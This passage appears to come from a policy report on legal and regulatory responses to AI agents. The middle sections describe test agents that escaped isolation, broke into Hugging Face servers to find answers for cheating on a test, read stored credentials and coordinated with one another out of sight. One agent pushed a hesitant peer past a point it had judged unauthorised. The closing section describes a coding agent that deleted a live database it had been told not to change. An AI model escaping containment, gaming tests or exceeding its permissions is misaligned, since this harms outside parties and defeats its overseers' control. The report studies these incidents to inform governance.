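Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions" of agents, according to the legal news service MLex. The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The ruling applies only to the facts before that court, so new evidence about how Perplexity's assistant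 connects to Amazon could change the result.

At about the same time, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant without waiting for a court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both moves as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

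A large website can therefore exclude an agent in a weekend, while the lawsuit against Perplexity is still unresolved after a year. A website owner could use this power to cap autonomy, for example by admitting only agents that stop for the customer's approval before paying. Amazon's block excludes Muse users whether or not they would have reviewed and approved each purchase. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act might remove the power to exclude agents by requiring large platforms to admit them.

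None of the three cases involves serious damage caused by an agent working on its own. The Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for such agents.

### Agents that left their tests

More serious incidents came to light in July 2026, while AI companies were testing how well their models could attack computer systems. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for answers that would let them cheat on the test.

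The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. The company says the events did not affect its customers' data.

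Anthropic and Meta then reported incidents of their own.

| Company | AI systems involved | Affected outside the company | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face and accounts on four other services | Shut down the research model, delayed training runs, tightened isolation and internet access, expanded automated monitoring |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Outside companies | Paused some tests and training, added layers of security and an automatic monitor |
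| Meta | Meta's own models | Outside companies | Said it was investigating |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious it was and restarted the tests. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. As at Knight Capital, having people who could intervene was not enough to prevent the incident.

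OpenAI's account also bears on the safety case for modular deployment. Drexler's argument for bounded components assumes that developers control what passes between them. Many of the agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, shared what they had discovered and divided up the work. These agents could write and run code, so they were much less constrained than a component that returns a fraud score. Still, a company that relies on separation has to enforce it with real security and check that it holds.

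A legal checkpoint would have to specify a human approver, because otherwise one agent could approve another's actions. In one exchange, an agent stopped because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI accepted tighter controls "at the cost of research velocity" and wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. Its measures limit what agents can reach during testing, and they also use more computing power to monitor the agents' reasoning automatically. None of the measures it announced requires a person to approve an agent's actions.

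Anthropic responded similarly. The company says it began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It later concluded that it had relied too much on a single layer of defence (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). It also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Its new monitor scans a model's actions and automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape a test (O'Flaherty, 2026, for the International Bar Association).

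The pauses were costly, and they show that a serious incident can make a company stop its agents temporarily without a court order. But they applied to research, and Anthropic still made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August, weeks after disclosing its incidents.

Anthropic could defend these decisions as consistent. Its test models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that it uses in released products, and OpenAI's also ran with reduced safeguards. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often customers' agents break into other systems. They do show what capable agents may do when safeguards fail, which is more relevant to assessing the risk of rare disasters than of everyday mistakes.

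After the intrusion, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*), and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defence. If the two companies had gone to court, the Perplexity ruling might not have helped OpenAI much, because OpenAI's agents acted from its own systems and no customer had told them what to do. OpenAI could still have argued that nobody at the company intended the break-in, a gap that Hawley and Murphy's bill on rogue agents would address.

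### Enquiries in the UK and the EU

The UK's data protection regulator made enquiries after the incidents and has not announced that anyone broke the law. Data protection law requires companies to keep personal data secure, including during research. A case would depend on whether the agents accessed personal data and whether the companies had taken appropriate precautions. The law is poorly suited to limiting autonomy, because an agent could do a great deal of damage without accessing personal data, and a company could comply by improving its security without limiting its agents' autonomy.

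The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported in October 2026, citing Euronews. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission has not found either company in breach.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. OpenAI's internal research model fits this description well, since the company never meant to release it.

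The Commission could reply in at least two ways. First, the exclusion is weaker for models that were already available, and OpenAI itself distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from the unreleased model. Second, the Article 55 duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also covers risks from a model's development. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase poorly describes agents accidentally escaping from a simulated environment.

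OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them over the July incidents, because it had no power to enforce the model duties until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An investigation could affect autonomy even without a fine, because the Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk or restrict a model's availability. In principle, it could require agents with hacking abilities to get human approval before they leave a test environment. But a provider would probably offer stronger isolation first, which would address the immediate problem and let the agents keep working overnight. If the lawyers are right about Article 2(8), the Commission could not demand either measure for a model that stays inside the company.

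### Contracts, settlements and changes without a lawsuit

Many disputes about agents may never produce a public ruling. The law firm FKKS expects many of the first important ones to be between AI vendors and their business customers. It also expects vendors to protect themselves with contracts that require customers to keep a human in the loop. Such clauses could spread human checkpoints faster than legislation would. But they could also create what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" if the vendor ships an agent that runs for hours and the contract makes the customer responsible for watching it.

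In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's accusation that it used software that automatically rejected more than 200 older applicants. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to train staff and adopt new anti-discrimination policies. Because the case settled, no court decided whether an employer must have a person review such rejections.

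The clearest change to a product came without a court judgment. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who had told it to make no changes. Within days of Lemkin's public complaint, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not alter anything. Separating the databases limited the agent's reach for every customer, while the planning mode would be optional, so customers could switch it off if the work seemed too slow.
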